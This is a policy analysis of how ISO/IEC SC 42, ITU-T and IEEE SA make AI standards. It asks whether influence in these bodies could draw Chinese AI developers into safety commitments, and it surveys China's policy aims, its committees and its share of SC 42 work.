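# Influence in International AI Standards Bodies as a Benefit for Chinese Developers

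## How do international AI standards bodies work, and who has a say in them?

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do, measure or describe something. It may define a term, set out the steps of a risk assessment or specify the format in which two systems exchange data. Three bodies do most of the international work on standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The first is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The second is ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The third is IEEE SA, the standards association of the engineering society IEEE. Engineers and companies can join IEEE SA directly.

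Chinese companies and agencies want influence in all three. Safety commitments are voluntary public promises by AI developers to look for serious dangers in their models and manage the ones they find. The two that matter most here are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the United Kingdom and South Korea announced in May 2024, and the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 through China's AI industry alliance. Whether influence in the standards bodies could be a benefit that draws Chinese developers into such commitments depends on what the influence consists of and whether anybody can give it.

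### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard does not become mandatory just because ISO or IEEE publishes it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes the main standards bodies as led by industry and driven by consensus, and their standards as mostly voluntary. Fort uses a taxonomy of standards that covers terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and the interfaces between systems, and found in 2024 that work on AI had concentrated on terminology and was starting to move towards management. A developer will usually care more about a test that its model must pass than about a definition, so the benefit of influence depends on which standards are open for drafting.

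A standard becomes binding when a law refers to it. The example most AI companies watch is the European Union's AI Act, which sets general requirements and leaves the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the detail. A developer that follows a standard the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In 2022, SC 42 set up a group to look for projects it could develop jointly with the European AI committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

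Trade law also encourages the use of international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them a special status, as ISO and IEC note at the front of the Directives, their common rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026). In substance, the agreement directs governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. ISO and IEC members may also adopt any of the two organisations' documents as a national standard. A text can therefore become part of the rules of a country that sent no experts to help draft it.

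Purchasers can do the same thing without a law. A ministry buying an AI system can ask bidders for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and a bank can require one in a supplier's contract. An auditor then checks the company against the standard, which is one form of conformity assessment. SC 42 prepared for this market early by holding a ballot on requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems. A developer that already does what the standard requires can get the certificate cheaply, while a competitor that works differently has to change its practices first.

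### SC 42: one country, one vote

JTC 1, the information technology committee of ISO and IEC, proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the new committee first met in April 2018. Its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

Each country has one vote in SC 42, whatever the size of its AI industry, and its national body casts that vote. China's national body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). National bodies can choose to be participating members, which must vote on proposals and drafts and contribute to meetings, or observing members, which may comment and attend. A participating member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observing member if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in SC 42.

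A company has no seat of its own in SC 42, so a Chinese developer that wants to work on an SC 42 text has to go through SAC, which appoints China's experts to the working groups that draft the text. The developer also has to win over China's mirror committee, SAC/TC 28/SC 42, which prepares China's positions in SC 42 and writes Chinese AI standards.

There are a few limited ways to take part other than through a national body. The convenor (chair) of a working group may invite a guest for up to two meetings, after notifying the guest's national body. Outside organisations can also hold liaison status, and those in category A may nominate experts, propose new standards and even supply convenors, but they have no vote. IEEE, ITU, the Partnership on AI and the benchmarking association MLCommons all hold this status in SC 42. An engineer from a Chinese company could in principle sit in a working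 group as the nominee of such an association, but the company itself could not become a liaison, because ISO/IEC admit only not-for-profit organisations. A commercial developer acting in its own name therefore has to go through its national body.

### ITU-T: companies beside their governments

ITU has 194 member states and over 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Every four years they meet in an assembly that creates study groups and decides which topics each will handle. The study groups then write the standards, which ITU calls Recommendations.

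Companies join as Sector Members and have the same standing as states for much of the process. A study group advances a new topic by consensus among the states and Sector Members present, and a Sector Member can also propose a topic directly to the assembly. A Chinese company can therefore attend the same meetings as the Chinese government's delegation and argue its own case, which SC 42's rules do not allow it to do at committee level.

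States and Sector Members have an equal say on technical texts, but not on policy. ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), which ITU's *Resolutions and Opinions* still lists as the valid rules of procedure, gives a Recommendation two possible routes to approval. Technical texts normally go through the alternative approval process, in which the director of ITU-T's bureau opens a four-week last call for comments from both states and Sector Members. ITU described this step in a 2022 draft of the procedure, and the edition it approved in January 2024 (ITU, 2024) left the process itself unchanged.

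Texts that have policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, normally go through the traditional approval process. The director asks the member states whether the study group may consider the text for approval. Only states may reply, and at least 70 per cent of those answering yes or no must say yes. If no state replies, the text goes ahead. The study group must then agree on the text at a formal meeting. A Recommendation has the same status whichever process was used to approve it.

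Companies have some say in which route a text takes. States and Sector Members can switch it from one route to the other by consensus at a study group meeting, but if they can't reach consensus, the question goes to a vote in which only states take part. A Recommendation on how governments should oversee dangerous AI models would very probably count as regulatory. So on the subject closest to the safety commitments, a Chinese company in ITU-T would depend on its government when the decision is made, much as it does in SC 42.

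ITU-T also has less influence in AI than its membership suggests. Fort reports criticism that its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, have left. Its mandate is also narrower than SC 42's. The assembly's 2024 resolution on AI covers AI technologies that support telecommunications and information technology, while SC 42's scope is artificial intelligence in general.

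### IEEE SA: no national delegations

Countries have no vote in IEEE SA. An engineer from a Chinese company can join some working groups as an individual, while in entity-based projects the company itself joins and each member organisation has one vote. Once the working group finishes a draft, a separate ballot group votes on it. IEEE SA has long required three-quarters of that group to return a ballot and three-quarters of the yes and no votes to favour the text. Its standards board then gives final approval.

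IEEE offers Chinese developers the most direct way to take part in standards work, since no agency in Beijing has to nominate them. Fort acknowledges that IEEE has a firm position in AI standards but does not consider it truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States.

### How an SC 42 document becomes a standard

The rules for SC 42 changed this autumn. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced that one rulebook would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements from 5 October 2026. Older accounts of how SC 42 works are therefore out of date in places. These are the stages under the current edition:

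| Stage | Text | Procedure | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week ballot of participating members, which the chair may shorten to 8 | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, plus a promise of experts from at least five of those in favour (four in committees with 16 or fewer participating members) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Drafting in a working group | Consensus in the group |
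| Committee | Committee draft | Written comments for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12-week ballot of all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6-week ballot of all national bodies | The same double test |
| Publication | International Standard | Corrections and release within 6 weeks | No further vote |

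Suppose a Chinese company wants a standard on testing AI agents. It first has to persuade SAC, China's national body, to file a proposal, because companies cannot file one themselves. SAC fills in a form that justifies the project, names a working group for it and nominates an expert as project leader to run the drafting. It should also attach a first working draft, or at least an outline. If the idea is immature, SC 42 can register it as a preliminary item, which lapses unless it becomes a proposal within 24 months.

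In the ballot that follows, SAC would need 21 votes in favour if all 31 participating members voted yes or no, and five of those 21 members would have to promise experts. ISO/IEC don't count abstentions or votes against that come without a written reason, although the secretariat may not judge whether a reason is good. The requirement for experts can be harder to meet, since a friendly country can vote yes much more easily than it can find an engineer with time to spare. If only the experts are missing, SAC can ask for a further four-week ballot to find them.

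Once the project exists, the working group drafts the text until it reaches consensus, and the draft then goes to the whole committee. Most of the bargaining between countries happens at this point. Members submit comments, the committee must respond to each one, and further drafts may follow. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as opposition of this kind. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and nobody has a veto. If it is unclear whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may settle the question.

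National bodies outside the committee can also vote in the enquiry ballot. Under the ballot's second condition, a draft can fail with 74 per cent in favour. This happens if only the 31 participating members vote and eight of them vote no with technical comments, because the eight make up more than a quarter of the votes. Yes votes from other countries would lower that share. One country therefore cannot block a text alone, but a coalition of eight might. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the working group deals with the comments, and the revised text goes to either the final ballot or another enquiry. A draft that fails can be revised, continue as a lesser document or be dropped.

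A project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months.

SC 42 can also choose from the start to produce a document with less standing than an international standard. A technical specification, meant for subjects still under development, needs a single eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting, with no separate limit on votes against. It may contain requirements, and competing specifications can coexist as long as they do not conflict with an international standard. A technical report needs only a simple majority, but it can only provide information. The technical specification is therefore the obvious option for a proposer whose subject divides the committee.

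### Who holds the influence

Through its national body, the state has the formal power to vote in SC 42, propose new work and appoint experts. A national body can also hold a committee's secretariat, which prepares drafts for circulation, compiles the comments and nominates the chair. ANSI, the American national body, holds the SC 42 secretariat. Diab has chaired the committee from the beginning, and since ISO/IEC now limit a chair to nine years total, a successor is probably due when the present term ends. ANSI will nominate the successor, whom two-thirds of the JTC 1 members voting must approve. The new rules encourage but do not require secretariats to consider candidates from other countries.

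Individuals, rather than countries, hold most of the positions that shape a standard's text. Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent the country that appointed them. Each country has only one vote, but working groups decide by consensus, so a country can gain influence by sending more experts, unless the committee has capped the number per member. A country with many engineers, and employers willing to give them time for standards work, can supply a large share of a group's experts.

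Convenor is the most durable of these roles. SC 42 appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. The convenor's national body must confirm the appointment, but only the committee can replace the convenor. If there are several candidates, the one with the most votes wins. If there is only one, Rossi explains, no ballot is needed. The post now carries more weight because, according to Rossi, every project must belong to a working group, whereas some used to sit directly under a committee. In November 2024, Ning Sun of China was convenor of one of SC 42's five working groups, and the other four convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan.

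Project leaders have narrower but more practical power. The proposer's nominee usually has an advantage in getting the role, because the committee has to take the nomination into account. The project leader reports to the convenor, normally leads the discussion of the text and stays in the role until publication. Unless the committee appoints a separate editor, the project leader also edits the text and so decides how agreed points are worded. Chairs, convenors and project leaders must all set aside their national positions, but no comparable rule covers their employers' interests. An engineer who has spent years on a company's test method will tend to find it sensible, even without any wish to cheat.

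A company's influence in SC 42 is informal but still considerable. It pays the engineers, gives them time to take part, and often owns the work on which a first draft is based. Whoever supplies that draft sets its structure, terms and scope. The other members then have to propose and justify amendments, because they seldom have time to start again. A company can also be a member of ITU-T in its own name, and it can vote in an IEEE SA entity project.

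Any benefit for Chinese developers would have to be something on this list, and in SC 42 a foreign government or rival company could give them hardly anything on it. Other countries can vote for a Chinese proposal, promise experts to it or support a Chinese candidate for convenor, but SAC chooses which Chinese developers' engineers take part.

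## What do Chinese developers and agencies want from these bodies?

Chinese agencies want other countries to buy and build on Chinese technology, and they see international standards as one way to achieve this. Companies have narrower aims, and a firm that sells cloud services wants quite different things from one that mainly trains models. An inducement has to appeal to the developer that would make the safety commitment and suit the agencies that control access to SC 42.

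### What the state wants

The main policy document is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with SAC, the internet regulator and the state planning commission. It sets three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in drafting at least 20 international standards. Participation is an easy requirement to meet, since a project counts even if China doesn't lead it or support the result. By November 2026 the market regulator, which oversees SAC, had counted 78 international AI standards whose development China had led, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

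The ministry's purpose is mainly industrial. It ties the international target to the global growth of China's AI industry. Safety and governance are one of the seven parts of its planned system, covering safety testing, robustness, traceability and ethical review. Of the 78 standards in the regulator's count, 49 concern particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 are general, and their subjects include security and trustworthiness. In an interview in Huanqiu's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*, Dong Jian, one of the main drafters of the guidelines, said that standards help to keep order in an industry and to set the threshold for entering its market, and that safety norms can mark technical red lines.

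In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced an Action Plan for Global AI Governance. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan supports dialogue among national standards bodies and faster work on standards for security, industrial applications and ethics through ITU, ISO and IEC. It also proposes a unified system of standards for computing power and standards for AI's energy and water use, with particular attention to developing countries. "Security" is an uncertain translation in texts like this, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both accidental and deliberate harm.

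China's mirror committee turned these aims into a work plan for 2026, which appears in *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation. Most of the plan is domestic. The committee wants to spread AI through industries such as petrochemicals and car-making, and to get Chinese chips and software to work together. Abroad, it intends to lead SC 42 projects on generative AI risk, machine learning and ways of adding knowledge to models. It also plans closer ties with ANSI, the European standards bodies, ITU-T and the BRICS group of emerging economies to give Chinese products more exposure and opportunities.

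The committee's international working group had set more specific goals in the summer. According to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), the group planned to convert Chinese standards into international ones, send SC 42 more proposals and take leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data. The committee also wanted other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including its methods for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

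Older policy shows the same priorities. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, coded 38 Chinese policy documents that bear on AI standards. The most common aim was spreading Chinese standards abroad (19 documents), followed by a larger role for companies and markets (18). The most common tool was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade (11). These counts are only a rough guide, because the collection goes back to 1997 and includes general laws on telecoms and the internet.

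The agencies already pursue influence by ordinary means and can propose standards without anyone's permission, but they can't make foreign members accept them. Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international bodies as rivalry with the United States has grown. In some of these bodies, such as the mobile telecoms group 3GPP, Chinese proposals are much less likely to succeed, partly because of their quality. The state would therefore value foreign votes and experts in support of a sound Chinese proposal, whether or not it concerned safety.

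### Two committees, two institutes

The mirror committee dates from 2020. By July 2025 it had 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups. Twelve of the groups were new since 2024, and ten of those dealt with uses of AI in particular industries.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is the committee's secretariat and organises its meetings and much of its drafting. CESI belongs to MIIT, whereas SAC belongs to the market regulator. CESI also runs the secretariat of SAC/TC 260, the national cybersecurity committee, which writes many of China's security standards for generative AI. An engineer who wants a role in Chinese AI standards will therefore eventually deal with CESI.

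CESI has a competitor in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another MIIT institute. In late 2024 MIIT set up its own AI committee for sector standards, MIIT/TC1, and gave CAICT the secretariat. A year later the committee had over 800 member organisations. At its December 2025 meeting, the ministry's chief engineer urged it to become a leading standards organisation with significant international influence. SESEC, which covered the meeting, expects more interaction and possibly competition between the two committees. MIIT/TC1 has already taken one of its sector standards, on testing AI in robots, into ITU-T as a new international project.

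This split would complicate any link between standards roles and safety commitments. CAICT founded the industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments, but CESI runs the mirror committee for SC 42, so rewarding signatories with SC 42 roles would require the two institutes to cooperate. They have some contact, since a CESI official is a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1, according to SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). The link might be easier to make in ITU-T, where CAICT's committee has its own project.

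### Companies draft and the state steers

Chinese companies do more than carry out orders in standardisation. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the process as enterprise-led and state-guided. Zhu found that only research institutes and private enterprises had drafted the national AI standards. CESI publishes the standards but depends on these organisations to draft them. A 2017 revision of the standardisation law invited companies to take part.

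In Zhu's account, the state starts the process by issuing plans, then supports companies by setting up committees and giving some companies access to public data and test sites. Later it supervises what the companies produce, and it adopts the finished national standards.

Government supervision can settle the most sensitive questions in advance. A technical document from the cybersecurity committee lists the main security risks in the training data and output of generative AI, starting with the violation of core socialist values. The committee took the list directly from a regulation issued by seven government departments. Company engineers could work on how to test for these risks, but they could not remove any of them.

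Zhu's evidence is stronger on drafting than on control, because a list of drafters shows who wrote a document but is little evidence of who could have stopped it. CESI sometimes leads the work, as it did with this year's national documents on connecting AI agents. The later study by Zhu and colleagues relied on documents as well, because interviews on politically sensitive subjects in China have become difficult for researchers based abroad. "Enterprise-led" is probably a fair description of the technical content, but it is less certain that enterprises decide which projects go ahead.

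If this is right, and several countries backed a Chinese proposal in SC 42 as a reward, SAC would gain a project to count towards its targets and some standing in the committee. A company would gain influence over the text only if SAC and CESI picked its engineers to draft it, so SAC and CESI would decide whether a developer with a good safety record benefited more than a careless one. If only SAC benefited, developers would have no reason to test their models any differently.

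### What a company stands to gain

A company that sells in several countries saves money when one set of procedures satisfies all of them. AI management offers some evidence of this, since China has adopted SC 42's management system standard as a national standard and a company can do much the same work for Chinese and foreign customers. Such savings look less likely for generative AI. At the mirror committee's December 2025 meeting, an Alibaba Cloud expert said that a planned Chinese standard on generative AI risk would borrow the framework of SC 42's text on the subject but need substantially different specifications. According to SESEC, the national cybersecurity committee rarely adopts international standards. The savings come from having a common standard, so companies that never sent an engineer to help draft it benefit too. A company that helps draft the standard also gets the chance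 to bring the text closer to its existing products.

That chance can give a company a head start on rules that its competitors must also follow. The best evidence for this comes from within China. In 2026 the authorities published eight national guidance documents on how AI agents identify, find and communicate with each other. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that CESI drafted them with Huawei, Tsinghua University, the software company Inspur and more than two dozen other organisations. A manager at Inspur described turning the company's experience of designing and securing agents into clauses of the standards. Inspur was also among the first organisations to pilot them, from December 2025. In May 2026 three government agencies called for wider use of key national standards, including the agent protocols.

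Inspur has an obvious interest in presenting its role this way, but the sequence is plausible. The company helped write the documents and tried them out before the government pressed others to adopt them. The documents are only guidance for now, but experts at the mirror committee's meeting thought they might later become voluntary or even mandatory standards. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) has since scheduled a separate mandatory standard on the safety of agent applications (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026).

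Many experts at the same December meeting urged the committee to publish China's national text on generative AI risk before SC 42 finished its own, to secure a first-mover advantage. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were also leading a standard for grading how well companies use AI, which SESEC expects to become a benchmark of a company's market position. These examples are only indirect evidence of what Chinese developers want from SC 42. The incentive is the same, but an SC 42 text is voluntary and takes longer to write.

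A post in a standards body might also help a company win buyers' trust, but the evidence for this is thin, and it is the weakest argument for seeking a post. China's mirror committee thinks consumers can't easily tell how capable AI products are, so it is writing a set of grades for AI phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Buyers normally look for a grade or a certificate, and a company can earn either without having helped to write the standard. A convenor's post might impress a few foreign customers who follow standards work closely.

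The benefit of good standing with Chinese regulators is better documented. The mirror committee helps MIIT and the science ministry draft policy, so its members hear early what officials are planning and can argue with them. In December 2025 it published three standards on large models that support the government's rules for generative AI services. Zhu and colleagues report that the state also gives companies financial rewards for distinguished contributions to standardisation. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, an older study from CSET at Georgetown University, found that Hangzhou required companies to join the local technology alliance before they could receive certain research subsidies, and that Wuhan reserved some of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an alliance took part. These alliances are not standards committees, but the examples show that Chinese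 authorities already have ways to reward companies for joining industry bodies without help from abroad.

Of the benefits sought, patents are the one most closely modeled on telecoms. Some standards can't be implemented without using a patented invention, so the owner of such a standard-essential patent can charge everyone who makes a compliant device. These fees are a substantial share of revenue for some telecoms companies. China spent years paying such royalties, and paid more as its factories made more products. Six of the documents that Zhu and colleagues coded encourage companies to obtain patents connected with standards.

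Zhu and colleagues expect patent fees to matter in AI too, since it is a general-purpose technology like 5G. They may be right about agent protocols, chip interfaces and formats for exchanging models, where products have to work in the same way to connect. Patent fees seem much less likely to matter for definitions, management processes and guidance on risk, which have made up a large part of SC 42's work. A standard for assessing dangerous models, for example, would probably contain very little that anyone could license.

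### The companies that want posts and the companies that build frontier models

Most of these gains suit large cloud and telecoms companies, which sell to governments, banks and foreign network operators and can afford staff who do little except standards work. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) lists some of the 41 people whom MIIT appointed to run its new committee. They included the director of Huawei's standardisation department, the vice-president in charge of standardisation at Alibaba's cloud unit, and senior AI executives from Tencent and Baidu. MLex (2024) notes that China Mobile and the other two big state operators were also represented. This pattern is at least six years old. EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* lists Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the speech company iFlytek among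 the mirror committee's early members.

DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are much harder to find in accounts of these bodies. They concentrate on building advanced models, so their testing and release decisions matter a great deal for safety. TechNode names none of them, though its list is incomplete. SESEC's account of the December 2025 meeting names Huawei and Alibaba Cloud as leaders of a project, mentions DeepSeek only as an example of a strong Chinese model, and does not mention the other three. MiniMax did join Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba in a Shanghai group on AI hardware and software, according to SHINE's *AI workgroup established to drive ecosystem development*, but that was in 2023 and the group was local.

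This suggests that the four have not sought the visible posts that Huawei and Alibaba hold. Any of them could still be among the hundreds of member organisations in each of the two Chinese committees, or have an engineer in a drafting group.

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have more pressing problems than standards work. China Electronics News reported in May 2026 that adjusted net losses for 2025 were 3.18 billion yuan at Zhipu and about 1.73 billion at MiniMax. Unlike Alibaba or Tencent, such companies have no profitable parent business to support them. Moonshot has been short of computing power. Within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had to stop taking new paid subscriptions from consumers because demand was close to the limit of its servers. In *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业*, Zhu and Jiang (2026), two engineers at a national research institute, saw the episode as a sign that safety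 governance, among other things, was not keeping up with the models. A company in this position may not want to lend a good engineer to a standards committee for three years.

Model developers have another way to spread their technology. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and build on them, and if enough companies do so, its formats and methods can become standard through use. Zhu and colleagues think open models may be a more promising route for China than closed Chinese standards, particularly in developing countries, although they describe reports of adoption so far as anecdotal. A developer that can win users this way has less reason to spend years persuading 31 national bodies.

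The difference depends on what a company sells as well as on its age and size. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reported that when MIIT set up the committee in November 2025, it made the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AGIBOT deputy chairs. Both companies are young, but their robots work near people and contain parts from many suppliers, so common tests and interfaces help them sell. A model that customers reach over the internet needs fewer of these, at least until agents from different companies have to work together.

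Developers' interest could grow for defensive reasons. The mirror committee is drafting a method for evaluating the alignment of large language models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. If regulators began to use that method, or the planned mandatory standard on agents, developers would want to influence the test before they had to pass it. Zhu and colleagues observe that generative AI companies don't generally share the authorities' interest in social stability, which gives the companies another reason to want a say. But most of this pressure would come from Chinese rules, so it would draw developers into Chinese committees first and SC 42 later.

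Alibaba belongs in both groups. It has a standards department, sells cloud services abroad and trains the Qwen family of models, so it could plausibly value influence in SC 42, and a safety commitment would cover its models. It has also invested in Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, but those startups don't necessarily share its interest in standards. Alibaba would probably consider an offer of influence, while DeepSeek or Moonshot would be more likely to ask for computing power.

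## How much influence do Chinese companies and agencies already have?

The Chinese market regulator counts 78 international AI standards, seven times the 11 Chinese-led documents that European observers counted in SC 42 alone in December 2025. Both figures can be right, because most of the 78 come from other committees and cover subjects such as warehouses, factories and water supply. Those standards matter little to a company that trains large language models, so SC 42 is the better place to measure how much influence an inducement could add.

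### What the official count includes

Sun Wei, a deputy department head at China's market regulator, presented the official figures on 24 November 2026. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that the 29 general standards were ISO and IEC standards. China developed the 49 sector standards through 15 technical bodies, and the examples Sun gave also come from ISO and IEC. Sun said that China had nearly 400 experts registered for AI work in the two organisations.

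SESEC had reported on SC 42 alone eleven months earlier. More than 100 Chinese experts were taking part in the committee's groups. One convened working group 2, on data, and another convened working group 5, on computational approaches, which also had a Chinese secretary. Chinese experts had led six published documents and were leading five more.

Most of the difference comes from the sector standards. People's Daily (2026), in *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards in use abroad?"), gave examples from four fields. China leads a project on using AI to run smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, and has published the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance. It founded an ISO committee on logistics, which more than 30 countries have joined, and runs its secretariat. It has also led standards on management and data in water supply.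 Some of this would hardly count as AI on a narrow definition. For instance, one of the published city standards is a data framework for digital models of cities.

Some of the 29 general standards aren't SC 42's either. In July 2026 China registered preliminary projects on how people interact with machines, including through eye movement and sensors that read muscle signals. It has also brought several standards on affective computing, in which machines recognise and respond to emotion, to the final draft stage. SC 42's catalogue contains none of these, and JTC 1 has a separate committee for user interfaces. Even if the regulator counted all 11 documents on SESEC's list, they would make up only about one in seven of the 78.

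The regulator also counts standards whose development China has led, finished or not. The smart-city project and a guide to smart warehousing have only recently received approval to begin, but Sun presented them alongside standards that ISO has already published.

By the regulator's count, SC 42 has 155 of the nearly 400 Chinese experts in all ISO and IEC work on AI, but the Chinese term it uses refers to registrations, so an engineer in three working groups is counted three times. The number of people is probably close to SESEC's "over 100". The regulator's figure of 40 per cent for Chinese convenors is correct for SC 42's five working groups, but it leaves out the six joint working groups and two temporary ones in which Chinese experts also work.

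Other Chinese totals measure different things. The 78 national standards that China is translating into 12 languages are domestic documents, and their number matches the number of international ones only by coincidence. At a trade forum in November 2025, Shanghai claimed to have led or taken part in 53 international AI standards, according to the forum's organisers (2025). One city can reach that number because "taken part" may mean only sending an expert to a group that someone else leads.

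Officials have reasons to count generously. CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study by an American defence contractor's research centre for the US standards agency NIST, examined the forms Chinese experts use to report their international work to SAC. The forms record posts held, standards drafted, votes cast and meetings. Several levels of government subsidise standards work and pay the most for contributions to international standards. This gives experts good reason to start projects and less reason to care whether anyone will use the results.

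### China's share of SC 42's work

In June 2026, the ISO catalogue for SC 42 listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. One of the five projects on SESEC's list, on training models more efficiently, had been published by then. China had therefore led seven of the published documents (16 per cent) and was leading at least four of those in development (8 per cent), which makes at least 11 of the 92 overall (12 per cent).

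| Subject | Kind of document | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process for managing data quality in machine learning (5259-4) | International standard | Published |
| Reference architecture of knowledge engineering (5392) | International standard | Published |
| Controllability of automated AI systems (8200) | Technical specification | Published |
| Classification performance (4213) | Technical specification | Published, under revision |
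| Efficiency of model training (42112) | Technical specification | Published |
| Machine learning computing devices (17903) | Technical report | Published |
| Computational approaches for AI (24372) | Technical report | Published |
| Performance in classification and related tasks (new 4213) | International standard | Enquiry |
| Risks in generative AI systems (25568) | Technical specification | Committee |
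| Description of machine learning models (25623) | International standard | Preparatory |
| Knowledge enhancement for pretrained models (25872-1) | International standard | Preparatory |

These percentages could be too low. SESEC's list dates from December 2025 and would miss any project China has taken on since. It also leaves out the big data standards that SC 42 inherited from an older working group, five of which are in SC 42's catalogue. Huawei led the vocabulary standard, and CESI, the institute that runs China's mirror committee, says China was the lead author of the others too. Adding all five would raise the published share to 12 out of 43, or 28 per cent, though this relies on CESI's description of its own side's work.

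China's share is above average on either count. If the 31 participating members that ISO counted in 2020 had shared the catalogue equally, each would lead about three documents, whereas China leads 11. China's rank is harder to determine because ISO doesn't publish editors' nationalities, so a comparable figure for the United States would have to come from another source.

China's share of the projects under way in SC 42 doesn't seem to have grown. In 2022, CIRA found that five of the committee's 32 work items (16 per cent) had a Chinese editor, one of them jointly with an American. That was double the share in June 2026, though the two counts aren't quite the same, since a project can have a Chinese editor without China leading it. Still, the number of Chinese-led projects has stayed at four or five while the committee's programme has grown by half.

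Only two of the seven published documents are full international standards. Three are technical specifications, and two are technical reports, which can't contain requirements. But three of the four current projects are meant to become full standards, including the rewrite of the specification on classification performance.

None of the 11 Chinese-led documents is among the texts that matter most for certification. SESEC's list doesn't include SC 42's standards on AI management systems, general risk management, impact assessment or the firms that audit AI management. It also omits the basic terminology standard and the new project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Two of the 11, the specification on controllability and the guidance on generative AI risks, deal mainly with safety. The rest are mostly about measuring, describing or building AI systems.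 China can comment and vote on all the other texts, but others supplied their structure.

### Leading a standard and getting one's way

Convenorships are better evidence of influence than the number of experts, because a country can register experts freely but needs the committee's support to fill a convenorship. Across the bodies it studied, CIRA found that Chinese members took a great many of the places that were unlimited, but that China held about as many of the contested places as other active countries did.

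By this measure, China has recently gained ground in SC 42. Wo Chang of NIST was convenor of the working group on data in 2022, and China now holds that post. China had only one of the five convenors in November 2024, so it must have gained the second within about a year.

The second post could lead to more Chinese projects. In 2022, three of the five projects with Chinese editors were in working group 5, the only one with a Chinese convenor. CIRA noticed a similar pattern in the committee on the internet of things, where four of the five Chinese-led projects concerned digital twins, the subject of a working group with a Chinese head. Convenors may help their compatriots start projects, but it is equally possible that countries seek to chair groups where they already have work. Both examples are too small to show which explanation is right.

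SC 42's American chair and secretariat limit what China can do with its own posts. When a Chinese-led draft meets an objection, someone from outside the Chinese delegation decides how serious the objection is, though the chair and secretariat can't remove China's projects from the programme. Several of China's sector projects belong to committees where China holds chair or secretariat positions. For example, its experts run the secretariats of three subcommittees on cities.

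A subcommittee with a Chinese chair can still meet resistance. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of JTC 1's new subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu. SESEC reports that the chair, Yu Yuntao, answered their questions and that a temporary group would clarify the scope. But the meeting also re-elected Chinese convenors for smart cities and for coordination on uncrewed aircraft, and set up a group on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain) with a Chinese convenor. SESEC was relaying an account from the Chinese side that mostly listed the delegation's achievements, so it may omit proposals that failed.

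Project leaders in SC 42 also have to fit their texts to work that other countries began. The data quality standard, for example, is one part of a series of six. Leading the guidance on generative AI risks has not given China a text it can simply adopt at home, though Chinese contributors may never have tried to put China's domestic requirements into it.

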